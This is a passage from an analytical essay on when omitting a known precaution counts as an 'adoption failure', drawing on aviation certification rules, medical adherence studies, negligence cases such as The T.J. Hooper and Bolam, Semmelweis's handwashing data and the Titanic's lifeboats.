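or one in ten billion, ten times better than the limit.

Now suppose that one in every hundred channel failures comes from something that disables both channels at once, such as the loss of a shared power supply. The chance of that is 1/100 × 1/100,000, or one in ten million per flight hour, which is a hundred times the limit. The chance of two separate failures adds almost nothing to the total. Making each channel more reliable in other respects would not help much, because both would still depend on the same power supply.

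The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The design with the shared power supply would therefore break the rule even if the supply almost never failed. Other shared causes include a leaking fluid, a sensor that feeds both channels, a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each, and an error in a specification that both follow. The guidance describes three checks for shared causes, in which analysts examine what is installed close together in each zone of the aircraft, consider outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and look for errors in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect both channels.

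Someone judging an accident can usefully check whether the manufacturer was right to treat the channels as independent. The criticism "They assumed that the channels were independent and never examined the power supply" names a specific precaution, while "They should have built a safer computer" does not. The manufacturer's safety assessment should show whether the specific criticism is true, since the guidance calls for a record of the assumptions and of the precautions against shared causes of failure. Probabilities are less useful for judging pilots and mechanics. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of their errors, so manufacturers have to show by other means that people can reasonably be expected to do what the design requires of them.

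A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. The calculation above applies only if both channels work at take-off. If nobody tests the standby for 1,000 flight hours, the chance that it has already failed rises to about 1 in 100, and the chance of losing both channels on the next one-hour flight is then about 1 in 10 million.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024, tightened the rule on such hidden failures. The FAA's guidance includes an example in which one failure has a probability of 2.5 in ten million on a flight and a hidden one has a probability of 4 in 1,000. The probability of both is exactly one in a billion. The design still does not comply, because the probability of the hidden failure alone exceeds a separate limit of 1 in 1,000.

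An advisory group recommended consistent criteria, including for hidden failures, in 2010. European regulators adopted its recommendations in January 2020, more than four years before the FAA acted. The FAA acknowledged that, until then, its regulations did not prevent the approval of an aircraft with a hidden failure that could combine with another to cause a catastrophe. They also did not require inspections for significant hidden failures, although the industry carried them out in practice. For an aircraft approved in the US in 2015, an accuser would therefore have to rely on the 2010 recommendations and the industry's own inspections as evidence of what people knew.

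### How often patients receive recommended care

People use building codes and airworthiness rules to judge particular designs. Medical researchers have also used written standards to estimate how often a whole profession follows its own recommendations.

The best-known estimate for the United States comes from McGlynn, Asch and colleagues (2003), in *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States*. They telephoned random samples of adults in 12 metropolitan areas and, with permission, reviewed about two years of medical records for some 6,700 of them. Expert panels had approved 439 indicators of good care, drawn from national guidelines and medical literature and covering 30 conditions and preventive care. Each indicator specified which patients it applied to and what care they should receive. Overall, patients received about 55% of the recommended care. The share was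 nearly 80% for cataracts but about 10% for alcohol dependence.

Records are imperfect evidence. A doctor may have advised a patient to stop drinking without writing it down, and the study would then have counted that care as missing. Many of the people the researchers approached did not take part, and those who did may have differed from the rest. But poor note-keeping alone cannot explain a gap of 45 percentage points.

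Braithwaite, Hibbert and colleagues (2018) similarly found in *Quality of Health Care for Children in Australia, 2012-2013* that care for children with any of 17 common conditions followed guidelines about 60% of the time. The two results do not show a trend, because the studies covered different patients, conditions and indicators.

A written criterion defines both the denominator and the numerator of such a rate. The denominator is the number of occasions on which the precaution applied, and the numerator, for a rate of non-adoption, is the number of those on which nobody took it. If a guideline recommends a particular drug after a heart attack for patients without certain other illnesses, two reviewers can go through the same thousand records and get nearly the same answer. They would each count something different if the instruction were only to "treat heart attacks properly".

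Researchers can count how many hospitals own a certain machine without any standard, but that gives only a rate of use. To measure non-adoption, they also need a criterion for which hospitals ought to have the machine. The criterion must be in writing for reviewers to apply it consistently, though researchers can write it themselves if they do so before looking at the results. This gives limited support to the strong version of the written-standard requirement. Measuring how common adoption failures are across a profession requires a written criterion, but establishing that one doctor ignored a known precaution may not.

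### The Michigan catheter study

A low rate of recommended care shows that doctors skip many precautions, but not how much harm results. The Michigan intensive-care study came closer to showing that. Doctors in intensive care often put a tube called a central venous catheter into a large vein, and bacteria that enter along it can cause a dangerous bloodstream infection. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes the study's attempt to prevent these infections.

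The programme promoted five precautions that federal guidelines already recommended. Staff were to wash their hands, cover the patient with sterile drapes and wear sterile clothing, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin where possible, and remove catheters the patient no longer needed. Hospitals put the supplies together on a cart and used a checklist, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step.

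Just over a hundred intensive-care units contributed data. Before the programme, the median unit had 2.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use. Within three months the median was zero, so at least half of the units reported no infections in that period. The mean, which the worst units pull upwards, fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, the researchers estimated that the rate had fallen by about two-thirds.

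The study compared the same units before and after the programme, with no control group. Infections might have been falling anyway, as hospitals paid more attention to them. Units that join a programme after an unusually bad period tend to improve by chance alone. Staff who know that infections are being counted may also become less willing to classify a doubtful case as one. The programme introduced several changes together, so the result cannot show which mattered most.

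Later studies addressed some of these doubts. In *A multicenter, phased, cluster-randomized controlled trial to reduce central line-associated bloodstream infections in intensive care units*, Marsteller, Sexton and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 45 units to start a similar programme immediately or later. Infections fell from about 4.5 to 1.3 per 1,000 catheter days in the units that started first, and from about 2.7 to 2.2 in those waiting. The groups began at different levels, but a general trend cannot easily explain the larger fall in the first group.

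The English result was less encouraging. Bion, Richardson and colleagues (2013) reported in *'Matching Michigan'* on a national programme that units joined in stages. The infection rate in adult units fell from about 3.7 to 1.5, but it was already falling before staff received the training and fell no faster afterwards. English hospitals were under pressure to reduce infections, and many may have adopted the precautions before the programme reached them. That would fit with the precautions working and the programme adding little.

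Together, the studies make it likely that many catheter infections before these programmes were adoption failures, but they cannot show which ones. If the precautions prevent two-thirds of infections, then on average one in three infected patients whose doctors skipped them would have become infected anyway. An investigator looking at a single patient needs the record of how the doctor inserted the catheter and how the staff looked after it. Even with that record, the answer to the sixth question will usually be a probability.

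### Justified departures

Some patients have good reason to go without recommended care, and they should not count towards a rate of non-adoption. Suppose a guideline recommends long-term warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, for 100 patients and 40 of them do not get it. Ten of the 40 declined it after hearing the risks explained, and five had bleeding ulcers that made it dangerous. Excluding those 15 patients lowers the rate of non-adoption from 40% to 25 out of 85, or about 29%.

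Careful researchers write known exceptions into their criteria, but no list can anticipate every patient, and doctors do not always record their reasons. Counting failures from a published adherence rate therefore tends to overstate them, and a hospital should not aim for 100% adherence. Later research might even overturn a guideline that a doctor departed from, but the decision still has to be judged on what the doctor knew at the time.

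A departure is justified if whoever made it had a good reason at the time, preferably a recorded one. An aircraft manufacturer that does not follow the FAA's guidance has to show that its own method satisfies the rule. The Hyatt engineers could have used a connection that was not in the steel manual if they had tested or analysed it. Duncan testified that he had made one of the necessary calculations for the two-rod design, but the commission found no record of it in the firm's files. When a technician asked him about the change, he replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept."

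## Judging conduct where no written standard exists

The Hyatt engineers broke a building code that was already in force when officials reviewed their plans. Courts have long heard comparable charges in trades that have no code, because people suffer losses there too, but the strong version of the written-standard requirement would rule those charges out. In such cases, judges decide whether the defendant met the standard of care, the level of caution the law requires of someone in a given position. Falling below it is not quite the same as an adoption failure, since a court also has to decide who should pay. But judges usually have to ask what the missing precaution was, who knew of it and what it would have cost.

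### Tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The next day a gale caught them off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow eventually sank.

The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts at ten every morning and evening. The morning forecast on 8 March included increasing winds. The master of another tow learned of it, saw his barometer falling and put in at the breakwater that afternoon, and three more tows followed him. The evening forecast was for worse weather. The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* heard neither forecast because their radios were not working. The masters owned the radios themselves, and the tug company neither supplied nor checked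 them.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the federal statute on ships' radios helped neither side because it covered transmitters for calling for help, not receivers. The tug company argued that the trade had not generally adopted receivers, and in fact only one towing line supplied them. Judge Learned Hand replied that common practice is usually reasonable but never defines what is reasonable, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices." He held the tugs liable.

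Lawyers often cite that sentence as authority for condemning an entire industry, but the facts did not require Hand to go that far. He found no custom either way, since some tugs had receivers and others did not. He reasoned that when some operators have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others "too slack".

An investigator can answer most of the six questions from the evidence, without a code. The precaution was a working receiver. The company could easily have known of it, since a competitor supplied receivers and its own masters had bought some. Other masters had acted on the forecasts that day, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the evening forecast. Feasibility is harder to judge because Hand wrote in 1932 that a suitable set "can now be got at small cost", but the barges sank in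 1928. The investigator would need to know what sets cost and how reliable they were in that year.

The barges were also in poor condition. The steam pump failed on one, and loose coal clogged the pump on the other. Hand thought sound barges would probably have survived the gale, and he held the barges' owner liable to the cargo owners along with the tugs. Two companies had each neglected a different precaution, and either one would probably have saved the coal.

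### Hand's formula

*The T.J. Hooper* does not explain how to tell a precaution a trade should have adopted from one it could reasonably ignore. Hand offered a method in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947).

On 4 January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines of the barge *Anna C* in New York harbour. Soon afterwards the barge broke loose with five others and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, the man in charge of it, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, and the *Anna C* sank with its cargo of flour. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss because of the bargee's absence.

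Hand reviewed a century of decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule. He proposed that the owner's duty depends on three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

B < P × L.

If a barge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking loose on a given day and would do $50,000 of damage, the expected loss is $50 a day. A precaution that removes the danger is owed if it costs less than $50 a day. Most precautions reduce a danger without removing it, so their cost should be compared only with the loss they would avert. With the catheter precautions, for example, that would be the loss from about two-thirds of the infections.

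Hand held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, in a crowded wartime harbour, unless the bargee had a good excuse for being away. The bargee in this case had made up his excuse. Hand declined to decide whether anyone had to be aboard at night. He wrote that there might be a custom against it, and that if so, this might be a case "where custom should control." He evidently thought custom could still matter under his formula.

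The formula helps with the last two of the six questions, feasibility and effect. It cannot show that anyone knew of the precaution. The estimates must also be ones a sensible person could have made before the accident, because afterwards people tend to set P close to 1.

### The glaucoma test

Barbara Helling first saw her ophthalmologists in 1959 for nearsightedness, and from 1963 she went back repeatedly about irritation from her contact lenses. In October 1968 one of them, Thomas Carey, measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure destroys the optic nerve. She was 32 and had lost almost all her peripheral vision. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or more.

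In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine eye-pressure tests for patients under 40, because so few of them had glaucoma. The trial court found for the doctors, but Washington's Supreme Court reversed and held them negligent as a matter of law. Justice Hunter quoted *The T.J. Hooper* and called the test simple, harmless and "relatively inexpensive".

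The court did not use Hand's formula, but the formula can be applied to the facts of the case. Carey testified that about one in 25,000 people under 40, or fewer, had the disease. The other figures here are assumptions. If the test costs $10, a patient's loss of sight counts as $500,000, and a single test always catches the disease in time to prevent that loss, then the expected loss without the test is $500,000 ÷ 25,000, or $20 per patient. The test costs half of that, so under the formula the doctors had a duty to give it.

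This leaves out the healthy patients who have a high reading. Justice Utter noted in his concurrence that an abnormal reading calls for other tests to confirm or rule out glaucoma. If 5% of healthy patients have a high reading and the further tests cost $300 per patient, this adds $15 per patient screened and brings the burden to $25.

| Patients | Burden per patient | Expected loss per patient | Is the test owed? |
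|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, test alone | $10 | $20 | Yes |
| Under 40, with false positives | $25 | $20 | No |
| Over 40, with false positives | About $25 | $10,000 | Yes |

The last row uses Carey's lower figure for people over 40, which was 2%. For them, no plausible rate of false positives would change the answer. Among younger patients, doctors would send about 1,250 healthy people for further tests for every real case they found. At these prices, the test is no longer owed to younger patients if more than about 3.3% of healthy patients get a high reading, or if a patient needs three tests before turning 40 instead of one. If eyesight is valued above $625,000, the test is owed even with the false positives.

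Both the profession's age limit and the opposite view were therefore defensible. Hunter gave neither the test's price nor its false-positive rate, so he had little basis for treating the matter as beyond dispute.

Routine testing of younger patients also fails the third of the six questions. Everyone knew of the test, but competent people had considered using it on this group and decided against it. The experts agreed, however, that a doctor should test any patient whose symptoms suggested glaucoma. If the evidence showed that Helling had such symptoms, it would be much easier to argue that the failure to test her was an adoption failure.

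Utter was uneasy about placing a "stigma of moral blame" on doctors who had taken all the precautions their profession commonly prescribed. He thought the court was really choosing which of two innocent parties should bear a loss, which is close to liability without fault. On that reading, *Helling* settles who bears the loss but does not show that the doctors failed to adopt anything. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), Washington's Supreme Court held that the *Helling* rule had survived a later statute.

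### When a profession sets its own standard

English courts have deferred to doctors much more than Hand deferred to tug owners. Under the rule from Mr Justice McNair's direction to the jury in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men" who have the relevant skill, even if other doctors disagree. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment in the Singapore Journal of Legal Studies, quotes the direction.

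In *The T.J. Hooper*, a minority's use of radios was enough for the court to condemn the majority that went without them. Under *Bolam*, a doctor who omits a precaution can be protected if a responsible minority of doctors also omits it. Part of the reason for the difference is that a judge can readily see what a weather forecast does for a tug, but lacks the expertise to choose between two treatments for a child who cannot breathe. *Bolam* also spares doctors from guessing which of two respectable schools of thought a court will later prefer.

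But McNair also told the jury that a doctor cannot "obstinately and pig-headedly" continue with an old technique once substantially the whole of informed medical opinion has turned against it.

In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, qualified the rule. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties. Nurses called the senior paediatric registrar, Dr Horn, during two frightening episodes, but neither she nor a deputy came. In a third episode his heart stopped and he suffered severe brain damage. The health authority admitted that someone should have attended. But only intubation (putting a tube into the windpipe to keep it open) would have saved him, and Horn testified that she would not have intubated him even if she had come.

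The case therefore depended on the sixth question, whether the missed precaution would have made a difference. Five experts said that any competent doctor would have intubated, at least after the second episode. Three said that the symptoms did not call for it. The trial judge had doubts about the three but felt unable to substitute his own view for theirs. The House of Lords ruled for the health authority. It pointed out that intubation would have required an anaesthetic and a ventilator, so a doctor could have had a reason not to intubate.

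In a passage reproduced in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, the House of Lords held that a doctor can be liable even when a body of professional opinion supports them, if that opinion is not shown to be "reasonable or responsible". The Lords expected this to happen very rarely. *The Bolam Test Lives On* objects that the profession still judges itself, and that in any other kind of case a judge would decide which experts were more convincing.

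An earlier case, *Hucks v Cole*, illustrates the exception. A doctor did not give a patient penicillin, although he knew that the septic areas on her skin contained organisms that could cause blood poisoning. Several distinguished doctors testified that they would have done the same, but the Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence. Lord Justice Sachs said that where a gap in professional practice exposes patients to grave danger, the court must examine the reasons for it, particularly if doctors could avoid the risk easily and cheaply. He found the reasons in this case inadequate.

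*Hucks* and *Bolitho* suggest that investigators who find that most of a field omitted a precaution should ask practitioners why. The ophthalmologists could say that glaucoma was very rare in people under 40, and the doctors in *Bolitho* could cite the dangers of intubation, but the doctors in *Hucks* had no comparable answer.

American law has also moved away from letting the profession decide. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes restatements of the law that courts may choose to follow. In May 2024 its members approved the first restatement devoted to medical malpractice. Section 5, quoted in *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025), defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers". According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, customary practice informs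 this standard but does not determine it.

Competent practice and usual practice can differ. If most doctors in a region have not yet adopted the findings of a good trial, their care may be customary, but colleagues could still regard it as below what a competent doctor provides. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, explain that juries will sometimes be able to override custom, and that the American Law Institute's restatement endorses evidence-based guidelines without settling how to treat guidelines of uneven quality. They also warn doctors that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. According to the Institute's notice of the article (2025), the approved drafts are its official position until it publishes the final text.

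All of these rules, including those most favourable to doctors, count against the strong version. Under *Bolam*, the court looks to what responsible doctors accept, which may not be written down. English and American judges have disagreed about how much weight custom deserves, but neither those who defer to it nor those who are sceptical of it have required a written code for liability.

### Handwashing in Vienna

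Ignaz Semmelweis measured the benefit of a precaution that most of his profession did not believe in. At Vienna's General Hospital, where he worked, one maternity clinic was staffed by doctors and medical students who also dissected corpses, and the other by midwives who did not. Far more women died of childbed fever in the doctors' clinic. In March 1847 a professor died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and the changes in his body resembled those in the dead women. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands, and in mid-May he introduced handwashing with a chlorine solution.

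*A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* (Stang, Standl and Poole, 2022) corrected errors in the surviving data and recalculated the share of women who died in the first clinic.

| Period | Women admitted | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | 18,793 | 2,117 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | 1,523 | 75 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | 312 | 57 | 18.3% |
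| June 1847 to February 1849, with chlorine washing | 6,189 | 122 | 2.0% |

The second row was awkward for Semmelweis, because deaths had more than halved before anyone used chlorine. He explained that another doctor held his post in those months, and that this doctor and his students rarely took part in autopsies. Deaths rose again as soon as Semmelweis, who regularly performed autopsies, came back.

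The comparison has other weaknesses. Healthy women who had heard of the first clinic's reputation tried to avoid it, and nobody recorded how ill the patients were on arrival. The hospital had also moved many sick women to other wards, where their deaths did not count against the clinic. But Semmelweis said that these transfers stopped when the washing began, which would have made the improvement look smaller than it was. Stang and colleagues calculated that hidden deaths could explain the low figure for 1848 only if another 360 women had died after being transferred, in addition to the 45 deaths the clinic recorded.

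Other doctors saw much weaker evidence. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) reports that a colleague published the first seven months of results in late 1847. About 3% of the women had died, partly because staff had examined a patient with an infected cancer and then other women without washing. Johann Klein, Semmelweis's superior, compared this with 5.6% for the first five months of the year and attributed the difference to natural variation. The 5.6% was probably a mistake, because one month's births appear as 912, apparently instead of 312. The corrected figure is 7.8%. In Copenhagen, Professor Levy objected that the small amount of matter under a doctor's nails could not kill anyone.

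In 1848 the first clinic's death rate fell to 1.3%, the same as in the midwives' clinic, but Semmelweis did not publish those results in full until 1861. He insulted his critics, and he could not say what the particles were because the germ theory of the disease was about thirty years away.

Whether a doctor who did not wash was responsible for an adoption failure depends on which doctor it was.

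The students in Semmelweis's own clinic had instructions to wash and could see the basins. Semmelweis blamed part of a rise in deaths in September 1847 on students and junior doctors who had washed carelessly. If he was right about the cause, those deaths were adoption failures, regardless of what professors elsewhere believed.

His successors in Vienna, Carl Braun and later his brother Gustav, rejected his theory. The clinic continued the washing half-heartedly, and in 1854 the death rate reached 9.1%. Even without believing in cadaverous particles, the Brauns could see that far fewer women had died in their own hospital while the staff washed properly. Lynøe and colleagues report that many European doctors adopted the washing while rejecting the explanation. The charge against the clinic's leaders is strong, provided that careless washing caused the rise.

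Levy is harder to judge. In 1848 he had one short series of results, a high starting rate that had already been falling, and a theory that did not fit the medicine of the day. He did not know that washing worked, but he might still have been wrong not to try it. If he had given it only a one-in-ten chance of cutting deaths from 5.6% to 3%, the expected saving would have been 2.6 lives per thousand women, for the price of some chlorine. Under Hand's formula, a person can therefore be required to try a cheap precaution that nobody has proved. Failing to try it may be negligent without being an adoption failure.

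A country doctor who had never heard of the Vienna findings on puerperal fever had a knowledge gap, but ignorance became a weaker excuse as the news spread. In January 1852, a medical journal's notice, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, described the evidence as "overwhelming testimony", so its readers at least had reason to look further.

When a profession doubts that a precaution works, that doubt is a fair excuse for an outsider who has to rely on the profession's judgement, but a poor one for somebody who has the figures. The difference matters when one organisation holds the best evidence, because it may know that the precaution works years before the field agrees.

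### Fair notice

The best argument for the strong version is fair notice, the principle that people should be able to find out what others require of them before they suffer for not doing it.

LabMD, an American company that tested samples for cancer, accused the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, of giving it no notice of the data security standard it had to meet. In about 2005 someone, apparently the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The manager's shared folder later contained a file with the names, birth dates and social security numbers of 9,300 people, which anyone on the LimeWire network could download. Tiversa, a security firm, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and the file reached the FTC the following year.

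The FTC accused LabMD of failing to provide "reasonable and appropriate" security and listed general shortcomings, such as inadequate training. In 2016 it ordered the company to set up a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), in an opinion by Judge Tjoflat.

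His reasoning was practical. In his example, the FTC later accuses LabMD of disobeying the order because its programme lacks some feature x. The FTC's expert testifies that any reasonable programme includes x, and LabMD's equally qualified expert disagrees. The judge cannot use the order to decide who is right. If the judge requires x anyway, the FTC can return to demand y and then z, and the court ends up running the company. Each violation could cost LabMD up to $41,484, or that much per day if it continued. Tjoflat wrote that punishing someone under so imprecise an order may deny them due process, and he cited Supreme Court decisions on fair notice.

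The ruling is not enough to support the strong version. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had been negligent, and it objected only to the order. Tjoflat also described an order that the court might have enforced. If the FTC had confined its complaint to LimeWire, it could have told LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. That order would have required a specific act that someone could check, whether or not a standards body had published anything. The privacy law scholars Solove and Hartzog (2018) called the decision "quite narrow" and far from crippling for the FTC.

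The same distinction applies to a charge of adoption failure. "LabMD's security was unreasonable" fails the first of the six questions, but "LabMD let staff install file-sharing software on a computer that held patients' records" passes it. The company could hardly claim that it had never thought of the danger, since its own policy prohibited the program. It would have a better defence on harm, because an administrative judge had found no proof of substantial injury and Tiversa's claim that the file had spread across file-sharing networks was untrue.

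Fair notice can come from many sources besides a published code, such as an employer's instruction, an earlier accident, a competitor's equipment or the actor's own test results. Such evidence may even be better than a code, because an internal memo can show what the actor did read rather than what a careful person should have read. But memos are harder to find than codes, people dispute what the memos meant, and a company that wrote nothing down may escape a charge that a more candid one would face.

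How much notice an actor should get depends on the consequences of the verdict. A fine of $41,484 a day requires a rule precise enough to obey. A finding of adoption failure carries no penalty by itself, but it can ruin a reputation, so the accuser should make a specific charge and support it with dated evidence. The accuser doesn't necessarily have to cite a clause in a written standard.

These cases contradict the strong version. The tug company had no code to follow, yet few people would think it unfair to blame the company for leaving its masters without a cheap device that a competitor supplied. The weak version still holds, because evidence such as a competitor's equipment or a clinic's own death rates can take the place of a code. Courts that apply negligence law to AI developers will have to work through similar evidence. *Helling* shows how easily an accuser can skip part of it,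 because a precaution that looks obviously worthwhile for one injured patient may not be worthwhile for the 24,999 others.

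## When the written standard is outdated or wrong

Unlike the tug company in *The T.J. Hooper*, an owner may have a code, obey it fully and still leave out a precaution that people have recommended for decades. The *Titanic* was legally allowed to sail with lifeboat places for little more than half the people on board. About 1,500 people died when it sank on 15 April 1912.

### The *Titanic*'s lifeboats

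Britain's Board of Trade, the government department that regulated merchant ships, set the minimum number of lifeboats in a table dated March 1894. *Board of Trade's Administration* (1912), a chapter of the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry led by Lord Mersey, traces the table's history. The number of boats depended on a ship's gross tonnage, a measure of its size, not on how many people it carried. Ships in the top class, "10,000 and upwards", needed sixteen boats hung from davits, the small cranes that lower them, with a total capacity of 5,500 cubic feet. Emigrant ships also needed extra boats or rafts with three-quarters of that capacity, for a total of 9,625 cubic feet. At 10 cubic feet per person, that was room for 962 people.

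When the Board drew up the table, the largest emigrant steamer afloat was the *Lucania*, at 12,952 tons. The *Titanic* measured 46,328 tons, but the table required no more lifeboats for it than for a ship of 10,000 tons.

| | People |
|---|---|
| Places the rules required | 962 |
| Places the *Titanic* carried | 1,178 |
| People on board | 2,201 |
| People the ship could lawfully carry | 3,547 |

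If the missing precaution is a place in a boat or raft for everyone, it was known by 1886. That year three senior Board officials pointed out that an emigrant ship with 1,200 people on board had to carry boats for only 216 of them. They wanted the Board to double the required boats and induce owners to add enough collapsible boats and rafts for everyone. In 1887 a House of Commons committee recommended that the law require ships to carry boats and other equipment that would, as well as possible, keep everyone on board safe in moderate weather.

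It is harder to say whether this was settled. Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, had considered extending the table and advised against it. He said that Atlantic liners had an excellent safety record, and that newer ships were stronger, followed agreed routes that avoided ice, and could call for help by wireless. He also thought that sixteen boats, together with the supplementary ones, were the most a crew could launch quickly, and that owners were already carrying more than the law required. According to the Press Association's *Titanic Inquiry*, a White Star Line manager testified that carrying boats for everyone would have been unwise and unnecessary because the crew could not have filled and launched them all. This view had some basis, since only about 700 people survived although the boats had room for 1,178, so more boats would not have saved everyone.

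Mersey saw "much force" in Chalmers's reasons but held that they did not justify leaving the table alone while ships grew to 45,000 tons. There was much more agreement on the narrower precaution of extending the table. In early 1911 the Board asked its principal officers in Liverpool, London and Glasgow for a new scale, and all three suggested a large increase. The Board's principal ship surveyor drafted a stricter one that would have given the *Titanic* about 2,490 places, or 1,750 if its watertight compartments had qualified it for a concession. Even an adviser who did not want boats for everyone told the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry that such a ship should have had at least 26 boats under davits. An advisory committee reported in July 1911. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1912), the official record of Parliament, a speaker complained that the Board had done nothing to carry out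 the committee's report in the ten or eleven months since.

The Board was therefore responsible for a standard-setting failure. Anyone alleging such a failure has to show what the standard-setting body knew, when it could have acted and why it did not. The Board had the warnings of 1886 and 1887, and the ships were visibly getting bigger.

The charge of adoption failure against White Star is weaker. More boats were feasible, since one of the builders testified to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry that he had ordered davits able to take four boats each. He thought the owners were waiting to see what the Board would require. But the charge is doubtful on the third of the six questions because competent people still disagreed about whether a large liner needed lifeboat places for everyone aboard, not because the company complied with the table. Mersey's principal finding, according to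 the Press Association's *Titanic Enquiry*, was that the ship had been going too fast after warnings of ice. Slowing down is a separate precaution that the lifeboat table does not cover.

### Compliance is usually a floor

American courts have had to decide how far obeying a safety rule protects a defendant. In April 1983 a couple and a two-year-old boy suffered serious burns when their motel room in Martinsburg, West Virginia, caught fire. The room had no smoke detector, and the local fire code did not require one in each room. The trial judge told the jury that complying with the code met the standard of care unless other circumstances called for more, and the jury found for the owner.

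In *Miller v. Warren* (1990), Chief Justice Neely of the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia ordered a new trial, writing that a regulation "merely sets a floor of due care". A jury may treat compliance as evidence that the owner was careful, but an owner who knew or should have known of a further risk must also take reasonable measures against it. Neely left a second jury to decide whether the motel should have had the detector.

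In law, breaking a safety rule counts more against a person than obeying it counts in their favor, which allows for rules that are too weak. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who violates a safety statute and causes the kind of accident it was meant to prevent is negligent unless they have an excuse. One excuse is that complying would have been more dangerous than not complying, so the law also allows for rules that do harm.

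Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported court decisions and found that compliance is almost never conclusive. But Geistfeld (2023) argues that courts defer to a statute or regulation when it rests on a policy decision relevant to the claim. If the drafters of the Martinsburg fire code had considered requiring a detector in every room and rejected the idea for good reasons, the motel would have had a better defence than if they had never thought of it. White Star could have made a similar argument, because Chalmers had considered more boats and decided against them. But he was defending a table the Board had written for ships a quarter of the *Titanic*'s size.

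An investigator who finds that an actor complied with a written rule should ask what its writers had considered and whether the actor knew anything they did not.

### The heart drugs that killed patients

A profession can also agree on a practice that makes people worse off. Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats, called ventricular premature beats, which are associated with a higher risk of sudden death. In the 1980s doctors had two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed these beats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives.

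The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that inference in patients with few or no symptoms. The researchers first gave each patient a drug and used a heart recording to check that it suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned the patients whose extra beats had been suppressed to receive either an active drug or a placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), after an average of ten months 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

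In *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989), the cardiologist James Maloney reported the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking the two drugs when the results came out, many of them for other conditions. He added that no data had supported giving such drugs routinely to patients with frequent premature beats, and that advertisements had played down the risk of the drugs themselves disturbing the heart's rhythm. The official labelling covered life-threatening rhythms and some milder ones that caused symptoms, so prescribing the drugs to patients with no symptoms was a custom and not a codified standard.

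Suppose a cardiologist in 1988 had refused to prescribe them to such patients. Colleagues would have thought the doctor slow to adopt a modern treatment, and an audit that counted prescriptions would have recorded each refusal as a failure. If one of those patients had then died suddenly, the family might well have accused the doctor of leaving out a known precaution. The accusation would have failed on the third question, because the evidence was about heartbeats rather than deaths, which GRADE calls indirect evidence.

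Most of the deaths the drugs caused before April 1989 should be attributed to a knowledge gap, although the profession could have closed that gap earlier by running the trial before the drugs became popular. A doctor who still gave them to the same kind of patient in 1990 would have been ignoring a published warning, and there would be a strong case for calling that an adoption failure.

The correction may have gone too far. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review from May 2026, accepts the warning for patients like those in the trial but objects that doctors extended it to people with heart conditions the trial had not studied.

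### How often trials overturn accepted care

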